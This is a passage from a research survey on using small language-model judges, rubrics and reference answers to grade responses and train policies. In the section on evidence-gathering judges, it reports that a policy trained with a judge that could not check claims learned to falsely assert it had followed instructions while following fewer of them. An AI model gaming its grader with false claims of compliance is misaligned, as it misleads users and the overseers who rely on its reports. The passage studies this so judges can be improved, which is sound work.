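The 8B judge with written verdicts needed 10.7 times as much judging time as the 1.7B probe. The whole training run was only about a fifth shorter with the probe, because judging calls can run in parallel and the policy still has to write its responses. The confidence intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap substantially. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the small judge can replace the larger one with much less judging time, but only weak evidence that it trains a better policy.

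The 8B probe was the most accurate on fixed responses but trained the worst policy, probably because it gave nearly everything full marks. A judge that gives every response to a prompt the same score gives the policy nothing to learn from. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four responses from late in training, and the 8B probe had scored every response above 0.95. With the 1.7B probe, that happened in one group out of eight.

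In these results, the weak judge had help from a stronger model beyond the rubric. GPT-4o supplied the verdicts used to train the probe to apply the criteria, and it also graded the trained policies. Because the probe had learned to imitate the model that did the grading, it had an advantage over the 8B judge with written verdicts, which had no such training.

Xie and colleagues ran two checks using members of the research team as graders. In the first, a grader who could not see GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with 90.9% of them on a general-purpose dataset, with criteria weighted by importance. In the second, a grader compared responses from the untrained model and the policy trained with the 1.7B probe, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained policy on 72 of 100 prompts and the untrained model on six. The rest were ties or unsure. This is good evidence that the training worked,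 but the second check did not include the policy trained with the 8B judge, so it cannot show which judge was better.

The policy trained with the 1.7B probe scored 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, up from 33.5% before training. This test did not use GPT-4o to judge the responses.

### Judges that gather evidence first

Some criteria are hard for any judge that only reads the response. One *RubricBench* prompt asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they are bad at counting letters.

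ReVeR's 4B-parameter judge can run short Python programs before giving a verdict. In this case it counted 16 p's in one response and 13 in the other, and chose the right one in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had written the same rule about the letter p, but its 8B judge can't run code. That judge chose the wrong response in all six comparisons, and in one it stated that only the response with 13 met the requirement.

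A judge that cannot check a claim may also teach a policy to make false ones. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can verify, to compare versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with different judges. Before training, the model explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in one of its 541 responses. After training with Rubric-ARM, a judge without tools, it did so in 56, while the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims and followed more instructions than before. Not every judge without tools has the same effect as Rubric-ARM, since a policy trained with Rubric-RM, which also has none, made only one such claim.

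How much the tool contributes to ReVeR's overall performance is hard to tell. Average accuracy over eleven sets of response pairs rose from 57.0% for the untrained 4B model to 68.1% for ReVeR. The untrained model could also run programs, so this gain comes from training the model that writes the criteria and the one that applies them. Both learned by imitating DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 71.7%, so the small judge learned how to judge from a stronger model, as with the probe.

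Programs also don't help much with criteria that require judgment. On the instruction-following pairs from *RubricBench*, ReVeR was right 75.8% of the time when hard rules decided the result and 43.4% when principles did. ReVeR used its own criteria in that test, so some of the errors may come from bad principles rather than bad judging.

When a judge grades an AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, it may need evidence that isn't in the agent's response. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updates a savings report and replies only that it is done. One criterion requires the Amazon spending in the report to match the account data. The report lists $1,147 instead of $1,832.48, but a judge that reads only the reply can't detect the error.

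In their system, Sauron, one model searches the files and the log of the agent's actions and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate check compares every claim with its source. For claims that need interpretation, the check is a fresh model call that sees only the claim and the passage it cites. The system accepts a verdict only if claims that passed the check support it.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks, using rubrics from a human-led process. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet criteria, while a judge that read only the response scored 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol is not a weak model, so the low score shows that even a capable judge does poorly at this task without the evidence. Sauron cost roughly $3 per task, about four times the other judge's $0.76.

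A judge that only reads still misses errors when it has the full log. In a separate test, Sanayei and colleagues planted errors in the records of agents' work, such as deleting a value that the agent had reported saving. The reading-only judge, now with the complete log, caught 84% of the errors and raised false alarms on 13% of clean records. Sauron caught 97% and raised false alarms on 2%. The log can record a successful save even when the value is missing from the final files, so a judge has to check the log against the files.

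On the original 100 tasks, Sauron disagreed with the human verdicts in 65 cases, all but three of them over how to read the criterion. One criterion required the next billing date to appear as May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", and Sauron failed it while the human graders passed it. A more precise criterion could settle a case like that, but better evidence cannot.

### How small can a reliable judge be?

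Nobody has established a minimum size for a judge, and the number of parameters is a poor predictor of accuracy. On *RubricEval*'s easy cases, Llama-3.1-8B had a balanced accuracy of 63.8%. The newer Qwen3-8B reached 81.7%, almost the same as Llama-3.3-70B at 82.9%. But a judge that does well on one type of criterion may do badly on another, as Qwen3-8B did with its written verdicts on science rubrics.

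Whether 82% is good enough depends on what the scores are for. Suppose a rubric has seven equally weighted criteria, and one response meets five of them while another meets four. If the judge's errors are independent and equally likely on met and unmet criteria, it will rank the two responses as follows:

| Accuracy per criterion | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
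| 65% | 46% | 22% | 33% |
| 82% | 55% | 25% | 21% |
| 90% | 63% | 26% | 11% |

Even the most accurate of these judges often fails to distinguish between two similar responses. Judges should do somewhat better on everyday criteria than on *RubricEval*, because it includes only disputed ones. These errors also matter less when the aim is to rank models over many prompts, and the choice of judge hardly affected the grades in Lin's exam study.

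The best evidence that a very small judge can work for training comes from the 1.7B probe, which needed a stronger model's verdicts on the same kind of rubric. An even smaller judge might be enough. The policy trained with the 0.6B probe scored 0.562, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the 8B judge's written verdicts, and 100 test prompts are too few to reliably distinguish the two scores.

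## Does the author's advantage come from extra information or from greater ability?

GPT-4o wrote a criterion requiring about 150 mEq of bicarbonate because the reference answer gave that dose. A model with better medical knowledge might have written the same criterion without a reference. A judge would apply it the same way in either case, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the author's advantage came from extra information or greater ability.

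Researchers can separate the effects of information and ability by testing weak and strong authors, each with and without the reference. If the advantage comes from information, a weak author that sees the reference should do nearly as well as a strong one. If it comes from ability, a strong author should do well without the reference. The benefit of the reference may also depend on ability, since a weak author might not recognise which parts of it matter.

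### Six authors, one of them with the answers

Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics for HealthBench prompts without seeing a reference. One of the six, o3-mini, also wrote rubrics with clinician-approved answers in front of it. They trained a separate Qwen2.5-7B policy on each set of rubrics and tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. The policies' scores fill three of the four cells:

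| | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Weak author | Qwen-7B: 31.9% | no result |
| Strong author | o3-mini: 32.4%; GPT-4o: 34.2% | o3-mini: 35.9% |

The policy trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored 3.5 points higher when o3-mini saw the reference. Differences between authors without a reference were mostly much smaller. Policies trained on rubrics from Qwen-72B and GPT-4o-mini both scored 32.7%, only 0.8 points above Qwen-7B's, even though Qwen-72B is about ten times the size of Qwen-7B. Qwen-32B's scored lowest, at 31.1%. Only GPT-4o's did clearly better, and it still scored 1.7 points below the policy trained on o3-mini's reference-based rubrics.

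These margins are small, and Gunjal and colleagues report no error bars for them. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) puts the standard error of a HealthBench score at no more than 0.8 points with 2,500 test prompts and 2.0 points with 500. That implies a standard error of up to about 1.4 points with 1,000 prompts, and up to about 2.0 for the difference between two scores. The actual standard error of the difference should be lower, because every policy answered the same prompts. But scores also vary between training runs. In another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues with what looks like the same set-up (o3-mini, references, all criteria), the policy scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%.

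The reference therefore probably has a real effect, though a single comparison doesn't settle it. Rubrics written with a reference also worked better in the test of judges on pairs of answers. The differences between the Qwen authors, however, are well within the noise.

The reference answers may also have helped by showing o3-mini what HealthBench rewards, apart from any medical knowledge they supplied. Physicians wrote the criteria that HealthBench uses to grade the policies, and clinicians approved the reference answers. The result for a policy trained on the physicians' own criteria counts against this as the whole explanation. Those criteria should fit the benchmark best, yet the policy scored 34.8%, no better than the policy trained on o3-mini's criteria.

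The largest gain in these experiments came without a reference or a strong author. A policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's 1-to-10 ratings, with no rubric, scored 23.9%. Rubrics from Qwen-7B, probably a weaker model than the judge that applied them, raised this to 31.9%, two thirds of the way to the best result. Writing down criteria in advance seems to help even when the author has no more knowledge than the judge, perhaps because HealthBench gives credit for covering many specific points. The gain may be unusually large here because the training and test prompts both came from HealthBench. In the separate comparison of judge sizes, rubrics added only 2.6 points for the same judge.

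### What happens when the judge sees the answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* does not show what a weak rubric author can do with a reference. The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave the extra information directly to a judge.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested judges on 200 questions: 40 on maths and reasoning from MT-Bench and 160 on business and finance that they wrote with experts. Six models answered every question, and three analysts marked each response as correct or incorrect. The judges graded the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference.

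Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a judge that agrees 80% of the time has a kappa of 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, tested a wider range of privileged information, meaning anything the grader can see and the graded models cannot. They list five kinds:

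- worked solutions or reference answers
- guidelines for rating responses to a prompt
- earlier human ratings
- search results
- descriptions of images, audio or video

They used two general benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and Vibe-Eval has 269 questions about images.

Together, the two papers fill all four cells for judges. Krumdick and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B as the weak judge and GPT-4o as the strong one. Zhou and colleagues use Gemini 1.5 Flash as the weak judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the strong one.

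| Test | Weak judge, no information | Weak judge, with information | Strong judge, no information | Strong judge, with information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues: single responses (kappa) | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Krumdick and colleagues: pairs (kappa) | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Zhou and colleagues: RewardBench (accuracy) | 82.1% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues: Vibe-Eval, reference answer only (rank correlation) | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.275 | 0.571 |

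In every row, the weak judge with information matches or beats the strong judge without it. On RewardBench the two score almost the same, so the information helped about as much as moving from Flash to Pro.

A stronger judge usually still does better than a weaker one when both have the same information. Information made up for most of the difference in ability in only one of the four tests, where the judges graded single responses and human references shrank GPT-4o's lead over Qwen from 0.23 to 0.05. When the judges compared pairs, the lead hardly changed (0.30 without references and 0.29 with them), and on RewardBench it stayed at around 6 points. On Vibe-Eval, Pro was no better than Flash until both saw the reference answer, which helped Pro more.

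Krumdick and colleagues stress that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong one that relies on its own answers, which held in one of their two tests. On single responses, Qwen with human references scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own answers scored 0.52. On pairs, GPT-4o was ahead, 0.64 to 0.56, although the confidence intervals overlap.

GPT-4o also does far worse than its average on questions it can't answer. When it compared pairs using its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on the rest. With human references, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.80. So the human reference helps mainly when the judge doesn't already know the answer.

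Having the answer doesn't make judging trivial. With the same human references, the five judges scored from 0.50 to 0.87 on pairs. Krumdick and colleagues also tried picking the response whose text was most similar to the reference, and the best version of this method scored only 0.38.

### Which information helps most

Zhou and colleagues gave the two Gemini judges different combinations of information on Vibe-Eval. The table shows rank correlation with the average human rating. Repeated runs varied by 0.025 at most and usually by less than 0.01.

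| Information given to the judge | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Rating guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

The reference answer helped far more than anything else. The guideline did almost nothing for Flash on its own but added 0.079 on top of the reference. It amounted to advice to accept a short response if it is correct, which is only useful to a judge that can tell what is correct. The human raters had also seen the reference answers, so some of the improved agreement may come from people and models comparing the responses with the same text.

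The RewardBench gains came from a different kind of information. Gemini Pro read 20 rated responses from each of ten subsets and wrote general guidelines from them, and the researchers wrote a guideline themselves for the hardest categories. The guidelines described what kinds of response RewardBench tends to label as better, without giving the answer to any particular prompt. This helps on RewardBench but might not carry over to other tasks. Because Pro wrote many of the guidelines that Flash used, Flash's improvement from 82.1% to 88.0% combines the effect of information from past ratings with that of a stronger model's ability.

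Worked solutions helped on harder material too. Experts compared 136 pairs of solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts rose by 0.37, to 0.71, when it could see the correct solution. Gemini Flash and Gemma 2 27B, the lightweight judges, did better with the solution than any judge did without it. A simple program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60, so the benefit probably comes more from knowing the answer than from following the argument.

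Privileged information didn't remove every bias. For each known bias, Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of Gemini Pro's errors on Vibe-Eval it could explain. With privileged information, the share fell from 73.3% to 63.6% for favouring longer responses and from 20.0% to 9.1% for favouring heavy formatting. The share for favouring its own responses stayed about the same (43.3% before, 45.5% after). The total number of errors presumably fell, so Pro may still have made fewer mistakes in its own favour. The percentages could also come from as few as 30 errors before and 11 after, too few to support firm conclusions. Krumdick and colleagues found that human references made judges less likely to pass their own wrong answers, so the effect of information on this bias is unclear.

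These results suggest that a weak author with a reference would write a useful rubric, at least for questions with a definite answer. But an author has a harder job than a judge. A judge can compare a response with the reference point by point, while an author has to decide beforehand which points are essential, which are optional and which alternatives are acceptable. The reference doesn't settle those decisions, so this may be where ability matters most, and it is why weak authors with references are worth testing directly.

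### Borrowing criteria from similar questions

Many prompts have no reference answer, but an author can still draw on other information. For each new health question, Dhole's *RubricRAG* finds the 20 most similar questions in a collection and shows the author, Qwen3-14B, the criteria that physicians wrote for them. The author still has to work out what the new question requires.

Dhole had Qwen3-4B grade responses to 300 HealthBench questions with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' own, then correlated the two sets of scores:

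| How Qwen3-14B wrote the rubric | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.426 |
| 20 random examples | 0.466 |
| 20 similar examples | 0.495 |
| 20 similar examples, no reasoning before writing | 0.545 |
| Fine-tuned on physicians' rubrics, no reasoning before writing | 0.457 |

The best result is 0.119 above the rubrics written without examples. Of that gain, 0.040 comes from adding random examples and 0.050 from switching off the model's reasoning. Choosing examples from similar questions instead of random ones adds the remaining 0.029, which could be chance with 300 questions. Looking up relevant rubrics beat fine-tuning the model on them by a larger margin, 0.545 to 0.457.

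Some of what Qwen3-14B learned from the examples was how to lay out a rubric. HealthBench gives negative points to criteria that describe a failure, so a response loses points when it "meets" them. Without examples, Qwen3-14B often got this backwards. For a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, it gave −5 points to "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so the judge would penalise a response for being careful. All five negative criteria in that rubric had this mistake. The positive criteria added up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a response that met every criterion would score zero.

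The same mistake probably explains why rubrics written without examples gave an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 for the physicians' rubrics. Even random examples raised the average to 0.397. With similar examples, only one of the five negative criteria for the labour question was backwards. A capable model could presumably learn this convention from one clear sentence in its instructions, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much medical information the examples provided.

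The criteria themselves provide better evidence of that. The rubric written without examples included urgent transfer and some danger signs, but otherwise stayed general. The one written with similar examples added preparing for transport and monitoring the mother and baby while waiting. Across all questions, similar examples reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no reasonably similar generated counterpart from 56% to 41%. The share of generated criteria that resembled nothing the physicians wrote fell from 56% to 42%. However, repetition increased, with 17% of pairs of criteria overlapping heavily instead of 13%. Repeated criteria distort the weights by counting the same point more than once.

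### Training an author to work without the reference

Another approach uses references during training and then takes them away. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, ran two copies of Qwen3-8B. The copy they call the teacher sees a science question and its reference answer. The student sees only the question and writes a rubric. At each word, the training process compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next word, and adjusts the student to be more like the teacher:

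loss = Σₜ KL( teacher(· | x, y*, r₍<t₎) ‖ student(· | x, r₍<t₎) )

Here x is the question, y* is the reference answer and r₍<t₎ is the part of the rubric the student has written so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match.

The two copies start out equally able, so the teacher's only advantage is the reference. The method is therefore a direct attempt to turn information into ability. The student can pick up habits this way, such as naming a specific quantity instead of asking for "an accurate answer", but it can't learn the correct quantity for a new question unless it could already have worked it out.

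Gu and colleagues tested the rubrics indirectly. They used them to train another copy of Qwen3-8B to answer science questions, again with a teacher and a student, but this time the teacher saw the rubric. No judge applied the criteria during this training. The model's average over six benchmarks started at 65.9:

| Source of the rubrics | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted directly | 69.9 |
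| Qwen3-8B, trained to imitate the reference-informed teacher | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted directly | 70.7 |
| The same general rubric for every question | 69.9 |
| A rubric from a different question | 70.0 |

The top half of the table is only weak evidence that the training made an 8B author as good as a 14B one, because the test barely distinguishes relevant rubrics from irrelevant ones. In the last row, rubrics for the wrong question produced 4.1 of the 4.7 points of improvement, and did no worse than the rubrics that the untrained 8B model wrote for the right question.

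Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher used the reference answer to correct for bad rubrics. But they describe the teacher as seeing only the question and the rubric at this stage. The benefit may come mostly from the training method. A better test would have a judge grade responses with each author's rubrics and compare the results with expert grades, as Dhole did.

Bablani and colleagues used the same teacher-and-student method to compare a rubric with a reference as the teacher's extra information. They trained three models on HealthBench prompts, and in each case the rubric worked better:

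| Model | Before training | Teacher sees reference | Teacher sees rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.169 | 0.172 | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.269 | 0.274 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.213 |

(The scores are for the best version of each method.)

They attribute this to the reference being only one of many good responses. Using the same KL divergence, they measured how much seeing the reference or the rubric changed the 7B teacher's word-by-word predictions. The reference changed them a lot on its own text (1.666) but very little on responses the student had written (0.189), which usually approached the task differently. The rubric had a similar effect on both (0.313 and 0.326) because its criteria apply to any response.

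This fits a result from Gunjal and colleagues. When GPT-4o-mini rated responses against the reference answers directly, the policy scored 31.7%. When o3-mini first turned the references into rubrics, it scored 35.9%. The information was the same, so the gain must come from turning one good answer into general requirements, or from a list being easier for the judge to apply. The comparison by Bablani and colleagues separates information from ability less clearly, because physicians wrote the rubrics for both training and testing, so the teacher could see from its rubrics what kind of thing the test would check. Bablani and colleagues accept that the ranking may not hold for rubrics that a model wrote or that don't match the final test.

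### Why it matters where the advantage comes from

Extra information has a source that someone can check. Anyone who doubts the 150 mEq criterion can find the dose in the reference answer and compare it with clinical guidelines. They can do this once, before grading starts, without trusting GPT-4o's knowledge of medicine. If GPT-4o had supplied the dose from its own knowledge, a reviewer would have to know the right dose already or work it out.

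A rubric written with a reference can still depend largely on the author's ability. In the boric acid example, a reviewer who compared the rubric only with the reference would have checked one criterion in seven. It would help if authors marked the criteria they had added, since these need a different kind of review.

A reference answer is also only as reliable as whoever wrote it. GPT-4 wrote the MT-Bench reference answers for maths and reasoning, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 made a sign error, calculated an area of zero and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3. These references were a strong model's unchecked answers, even though they looked like privileged information, so a judge that relied on them was trusting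 GPT-4 to be correct.

Mistakes like this do more harm than having no reference. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference:

| Reference | Agreement with analysts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, with an error added | 0.21 |

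The judges mostly ignored an irrelevant reference but tended to follow a wrong one. The difference between the human references and GPT-4o's confirmed answers was not statistically significant. This suggests that a strong model can write the references as long as people check them, because the check turns the model's answers into information that others can rely on.

Developers can also test an author's ability on questions with known answers. But a good average can hide poor performance on the questions that matter most, those the author gets wrong. GPT-4o's kappa on pairs, with its own answers as references, was 0.64 overall but 0.14 on the questions it got wrong. Developers can't identify such questions without checked answers.

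## When is a rubric an answer key, and when does it leave the judging to the judge?

Whatever the source of the author's knowledge, it only helps a weak judge if the author writes it into the criteria. Authors can write down more or less of it, as three versions of the dosing criterion from the bicarbonate example show:

| Criterion | What the judge has to know |
|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | How to find a dose and a time span, and whether a number is close enough to 150 |
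| Recommends only a small part of the total deficit in the first four hours | The total deficit (780 mEq), which the judge must find in the response or calculate, and what counts as a small part |
| Recommends a safe first dose | How much bicarbonate is safe for a 65 kg man with severe acidosis |

The top row is an answer-key criterion and the bottom row is a judgment criterion. Criteria further down the table require more medical knowledge from the judge but accept more answers. A response that recommends 200 mEq might fail the top criterion and pass the other two. Whether it deserves to pass is a medical question, which the rubric's writer settled in advance in the top criterion.

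"Explains the risk clearly" is also a judgment criterion, but it is harder to turn into an answer key. An author who knows the safe dose can write it in the rubric, but has no similar fact to write down for clarity. Even if the author lists the points a response should mention, a response can mention them all and still be confusing.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw almost the same distinction in *QUBRIC*, a method for training models with rubric rewards. They call a criterion "constitutive" if the judge can check it using only the criterion and the response. An example is a criterion that the response explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. "Provides a scientifically accurate explanation" is "presupposing", because the judge must already know the explanation. They treat the difference as a matter of degree.

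Many practical rubrics are close to answer keys, but applying them takes more than matching words. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the judge gets one response and one criterion and decides whether the response contains a specific piece of reasoning. A response can pass a criterion about misaligned incentives without using the term "principal-agent problem". The judge therefore has to recognise the idea in other words, though it doesn't have to identify which issue matters in the task.

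### Grading exams with and without the official answer

Lin's study of Taiwanese exams is the most direct test of how an answer key affects a judge. Lin chose 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects, including chemistry, civics and English. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, extracted the marking criteria, and the official answers where examiners had published them.

Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered all 24 questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. The same six configurations then graded every answer sheet three times. Frontier judges also graded every sheet once, and the cheaper models repeated some of the grading with parts of the rubric removed. The study contains 5,760 verdicts.

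The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the answers were to 24 different questions, some presumably harder than others. But the other comparisons also suggest that the choice of judge mattered little. More reasoning effort raised Luna's own exam score from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, while more effort from a judge changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. The frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones.

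Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured reliability by intraclass correlation:

| What the judge saw besides the question and the response | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and marking criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Also removing the official answer raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. The judge's effort then began to matter, with Luna's scores differing from the original consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

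The gaps between the writers' scores shrank to 30–36% of their original size on questions that the judges could only check against the official answer. The gaps stayed as wide as before on one maths question and one civics question, which the judges could work out for themselves. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o judged far worse on questions it couldn't answer.

The writers' six prose essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether the judges had a marking scheme with 26 levels or no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may be unable to tell good prose from bad. Human graders could settle that, but none graded any of the study's answers.

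Three of the 12 questions in the removal test were essays with no official answer, so removing their criteria left the judge with nothing to grade against. The finding that criteria add nothing to an official answer is therefore based on the other nine questions, and only some of those separated the writers to begin with.

The study also provides little evidence about rubrics that a model invents, because GPT-5.6 Sol copied out decisions that examiners had already made about what was correct and how many points it was worth. The judges were cheap only compared with frontier models, and Lin tested none as weak as the 1B to 8B judges in RocketEval, so the title's claim that grading doesn't need intelligence is too strong.

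### When the official answer is not enough

On German law exams, by contrast, GPT-5 agreed more closely with human graders when it had a sample solution and a point scheme. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade 87 student answers with both documents, either one or neither in *GradeLegal*. They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With both documents, GPT-5 scored 0.91 on the 16 public-law answers, as high as the agreement between the instructor and human assistants, and 0.60 on the 71 criminal-law answers. With neither, it scored 0.58 on public law and 0.31 on criminal law.

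Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, that the point scheme on its own helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did. In Lin's study, the official answer accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

The type of answer probably explains the difference. Many of Lin's questions had short answers worth a few points, so the official answer made fairly clear what deserved credit. The criminal-law papers averaged about 6,600 words. A sample solution for one of them shows one good answer, but only the point scheme records how many points each part is worth and which mistakes matter most.

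A sample solution also favours one line of argument. German examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it reaches a different result. Nagl therefore recommends criteria that give credit for the argument whatever its conclusion. Such criteria are fairer to the student but leave more to the judge, who has to recognise a sound legal argument that the rubric's author may not have thought of.

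Even a judge with the correct answer can miss fundamental errors. Nagl describes a Polish study of an exam for a public-procurement appeals board, in which the judge had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The judge gave three model-written rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The bicarbonate rubric was similarly lenient towards a fivefold overdose. A rubric could list fatal errors separately, but nobody tested whether that would have changed the Polish result.

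### Opposite instructions for rubric authors

Two projects have given rubric authors nearly opposite instructions about facts. One is *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of rubrics for training judges. Its prompt divides criteria into hard rules, which come directly from the user's request, and principles, which describe good responses in general. If the better of two example responses correctly called Zeus a myth, the model writing the rubric has to turn that into a principle that applies to any subject. An item is invalid if it mentions "concrete facts, names, events, or topics".

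Zhang and colleagues tell the rubric writer to put every detail needed to check a criterion in the criterion itself, and not to write "abstract rubrics requiring the grader's own knowledge". Under this rule, the bicarbonate rubric has to give the dose, whereas the *OpenRubrics* rule would make the criterion something like "the response gives an accurate and specific recommendation".

Abstract principles are easier to reuse. One sample rubric in *OpenRubrics*, for a prompt that asks for a vivid character description, includes "use original expressions" and "maintain a consistent tone", which would suit thousands of other writing prompts, whereas a criterion that gives a dose of 150 mEq is useful for only one question. A small model can also learn to write abstract principles without knowing the facts behind each question, and Liu and colleagues trained 4B and 8B models to do so.

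Principles also allow for a wider range of good answers, because they don't prescribe the content. In a *QUBRIC* example about Angular, a framework for building websites, all four sample responses failed three overly specific criteria because they set up a form in a different but valid way. That rubric came from a simplified version of the method, used for comparison, but even the full method produced a criterion that required one particular Angular feature. Three of the four responses didn't use that feature, and it isn't the only way to do the job.

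Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by rewriting the question. They choose one or two key points from strong models' answers and write a new question to which those points are the only correct core answer. For example, "Explain how can I do machine learning trading" becomes a question about a trading model that does well on past data but loses money in live use. The criterion requires the response to identify that information from the future leaked into the training data. A judge needs little knowledge of finance to check this, but the policy trains on a narrower question than the one the user asked.

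The *OpenRubrics* approach leaves more to the judge. In another of its examples, the user wants an opinion on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, with a quotation from a recent article and the article's publication date. The rubric requires a quotation and a date but doesn't help the judge tell whether the article exists.

An untrained Qwen3-8B that both wrote and applied rubrics averaged 57.7% on tests of choosing the better response. After Liu and colleagues trained one copy to write rubrics and another to apply them, the average rose to 70.1%. This suggests that small judges need training to use such rubrics well, but some of the gain may come from better rubrics. Abstract criteria can also help without training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 71.3% with rubrics written by GPT-4.1-mini and 64.9% without rubrics.

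### What the judge still decides

Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of four judges with those of Claude Sonnet 4 and found somewhat better agreement on answer-key criteria. The average kappa was 0.72 on criteria that contained the required content and 0.61 on criteria that relied on the judge's knowledge. All four judges showed a difference in this direction, but its size is uncertain because only 59 of the 5,386 criteria relied on the judge's knowledge.

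Judges differ in how strict they are, even when the rubric states the required content. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to look for concepts and accept other wording, such as "SA/V ratio" for "surface-area-to-volume ratio". People checked 100 verdicts from each judge and found that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. A response that only hints at the required point may therefore pass with one judge and fail with another.

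Experts also read criteria differently. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts applied the same expert-written rubrics and agreed at a kappa of 0.589. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well (0.603 and 0.605), and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed slightly less (0.535). A stronger judge can do little to resolve disagreements between experts.

A judge may also overrule the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked judges to grade against the reference they received. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Most of the judges' errors were rejections of responses that matched the reference.

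When the replacements were plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o scored 77.1%. That may be why the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study mostly followed faulty references, whose errors were believable. A judge that relies on its own knowledge might catch a mistake in the rubric, but it might also reject a correct criterion it wrongly believes is false. So the judge's knowledge can affect the grade even when the rubric contains the complete answer.

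### Replacing the judge with a program

A computer program contains only the knowledge its author puts into it, so it is the extreme case of a judge that has no judgment of its own. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) tested programs as judges, using a method called ExecJudges. The programs graded how relevant a text is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3 for most of the data. Human assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, had already graded the same texts.

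For each query, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three short Python programs. Each program checks whether a text is on the subject, contains some answer, contains the exact answer and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns each program's results into a grade, and the system averages the three grades and rounds down. No language model reads the texts that the programs grade.

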